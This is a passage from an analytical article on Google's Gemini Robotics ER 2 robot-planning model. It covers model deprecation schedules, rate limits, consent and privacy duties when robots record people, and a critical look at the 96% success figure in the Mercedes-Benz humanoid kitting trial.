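On its price list, Google warns that preview models may change before they become stable and have tighter rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send. Ten robots that each send one request a second would need 600 a minute. Google has also withdrawn both of ER 2's predecessors soon after replacing them:

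| Model | Released | Shutdown announced | Shut down | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER 1.5 | 25 September 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days |
| ER 1.6 | 14 April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 32 days |

Google announced each shutdown on the day it released the next model. ER 1.6 lasted four and a half months, and ER 2 is already more than four months old.

Google tells users to upgrade by replacing the old model's name in their code with the new one. That may be enough for a program that labels photographs, but a robot maker has to check that the robot still behaves properly. Testing 40 tasks 50 times each, at three minutes per attempt, would take one robot 100 hours, or twelve and a half eight-hour days. ER 1.5's users had only 12 working days. If the new model does worse on some tasks, the maker also needs time to rewrite prompts and function descriptions and test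 again.

A robot maker can prepare by keeping a set of recorded videos with known answers and running them through each new model on its first day. Running the same videos once a week would also show whether Google had changed the model without changing its name. Having a second planner from another company ready also helps.

General availability, the status after preview, wouldn't solve the problem. Google made Argon generally available on 13 October, and from 15 December it will send all requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. A robot that uses Argon will keep working, but its planner will change after only nine weeks. Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which makes those answers slower and more expensive.

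In November, Google introduced tool retrieval, which lets a model look up functions in a large library instead of receiving the whole list with every request. This would suit a robot with hundreds of skills, but ER 2 can't use it because it builds on Gemini 3.5 and tool retrieval requires 3.6 or later. Google also released Gemini Decision 1, which makes fast yes-or-no and multiple-choice judgements about images and video. One of ER 2's main jobs, sorting a video into one of five progress bands, is a judgement of this kind, so Decision 1 could compete with ER 2 there, although Google didn't present it as a robotics model.

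A robot maker also depends on its network connection. A robot that uses On-Device 2 could finish a grasp after losing its connection, but it would have no planner to choose the next step. If the connection and Google's servers together work 99.5% of the time, a robot that runs day and night has no planner for about 3.6 hours a month. That may do little harm if it happens in one long failure at night, but hundreds of short failures would interrupt the robot in the middle of its tasks.

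### When the robot records people

A robot running ER 2 sends Google the faces and voices of anyone nearby. Google's terms therefore require developers to tell identifiable people that Google may receive and use their data, and to get their consent, before letting them interact with the model or be in the area around it. Developers must also make reasonable efforts to collect less of this data, for example by blurring faces or running the robot where there are no people.

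These duties are manageable in a laboratory with five staff. In a home, the owner can agree, but a visitor may walk in before anyone has explained the robot, and a toddler can't consent. In a shop or on a street, the developer would have to ask every passer-by. Consent is difficult at work too, because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer, and European data protection authorities often don't accept such consent as freely given. A developer who meets Google's terms may still be breaking local law.

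Faces have to be blurred on the robot or a local computer, before the picture leaves the building. Blurring doesn't hide a person's voice, clothing or way of walking, and the software will miss some faces. It may also remove information ER 2 needs, such as whether a person is looking at the cup the robot is holding out.

The terms make it hard to use ER 2 to stop a humanoid when somebody comes near, because the model needs pictures of that person, who may not have consented. A developer could have a local sensor stop the robot and pause the upload whenever a stranger appears. The local sensor would then protect the stranger, which is better than relying on ER 2 because Google bans safety-critical use of the model.

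Google said in its May price list that it used content from ER 1.6's free tier, but not its paid tier, to improve its products. If the same applies to ER 2, a student who tests a robot at home for free may be giving Google footage of their flatmates for this purpose, so it is worth paying a dollar or two an hour for the paid tier.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

The best-known industrial use of an ER model is a trial that Google announced on 10 November, along with Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada called the new model Google's most capable VLA. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

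These are relative gains, so 100% means that the success rate doubled, not that the robot always succeeded. The Chinese technology site 智东西 gives three examples in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026):

| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

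The cup result is a relative gain of about 159%, outside Google's range, so the range must describe averages over groups of tasks. Some tasks in each group probably improved much less than these three.

For the trial, Google DeepMind worked with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container, a task carmakers call kitting. An ER model tracked the whole workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

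In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报, Apptronik's chief executive Jeff Cardenas described a marked improvement after only a few weeks of additional training. He said performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. This is encouraging because robots often do much worse outside the place where they learned a task, but he gave no figure for the drop.

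The planner may not have been ER 2. 凤凰网 and Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) call it "Gemini Robotics ER" or the "embodied reasoning model", without a version number. ER 2 is the most likely candidate because it was the only ER model publicly available by November. But the trial may have started before July, and Google could have given its partners an unreleased version.

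Google also hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast they worked. If the robots succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, the true success rate could be from about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

If a robot makes 500 picks in a shift with a 96% success rate, 20 fail. If a worker needs 30 seconds to fix each failure, that takes ten minutes per shift, which a factory might accept. If each failure stops the line for a minute, the factory loses 20 minutes of production. 智东西 quotes an online commenter who similarly objected that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

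The result also depends on what Google counted as one success. If it counted single brackets, a kit of ten would be correct only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If it counted whole kits of ten, each pick would succeed about 99.6% of the time, and 500 picks would include two failures instead of 20. Google may also have counted a bracket the robot dropped and picked up again as a success.

An unnoticed failure is worse than a dropped bracket because the wrong part may end up in a car. The ER model is meant to catch such failures, but this is hard when most picks succeed. If ER 2 were equally accurate on successes and failures, at the 82.4% it scored on Google's videos, it would catch about 16 of the 20 failures. It would also raise about 84 false alarms over the 480 good picks, so only one alarm in six would be real. The model would probably do better on a single familiar task with a fixed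 camera, but a barcode on each container or a scale beneath it would still be a cheaper and more reliable check.

Speed also matters. Making 500 picks in an eight-hour shift means one every 58 seconds, which is slow for a person. A robot that took ten seconds per pick would make 2,880 picks and, at the same success rate, 115 failures. Mercedes-Benz would need to compare the robot's pace and errors with those of its own workers, but neither Gasgoo nor 凤凰网 gives figures for the workers. Google calls the trial a proof of concept. It shows that the two-model arrangement can work on a real production line, but doesn't establish whether the arrangement is worth paying for.

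### A reasoning layer for other companies' robots

Google's partners build the robots in these demonstrations, and Google supplies the models. The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, reports that Parada aims to build "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot".

In Huxiu, DongX compares this with Android, the Google operating system that runs on billions of phones made by other companies. Robots have no standard body, so a company that commits to humanoids gives up the market for wheeled robots and factory arms. A planner can serve all of them if each robot's software offers functions for it to call. DongX expects Google to also move into warehouse scheduling and industrial automation, where many machines already perform single actions reliably but can't easily coordinate when the work changes.

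DongX also thinks it is too early to call ER 2 the Android of robots. Phones have fairly similar hardware, while robots differ in their joints, sensors, load limits and safety requirements. Android runs on the phone, and its core is open source, so a phone maker can keep using an old version for years. ER 2 runs on Google's servers, and a robot maker can lose access with a month's notice.

Video from a factory can reveal how the factory makes its products, how fast it works and where it has problems. DongX doubts that every manufacturer will stream this video continuously to an outside company, or hand over control of a core system. A paid contract may keep the footage out of Google's training data, but it still leaves the factory. DongX considers knowledge of a particular production line one of the main things a robot company can offer that Google can't, which is another reason to protect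 the recordings.

Google may have less power over robot makers than the comparison suggests. Planners from OpenAI and Anthropic can call a robot's functions just as ER 2 does, so a robot maker unhappy with Google's price or terms could switch after some rewriting and testing. Switching would be much harder for a company that also depends on Google's VLA, as in the Mercedes-Benz trial, because it would have to retrain the software that moves the robot's hands.
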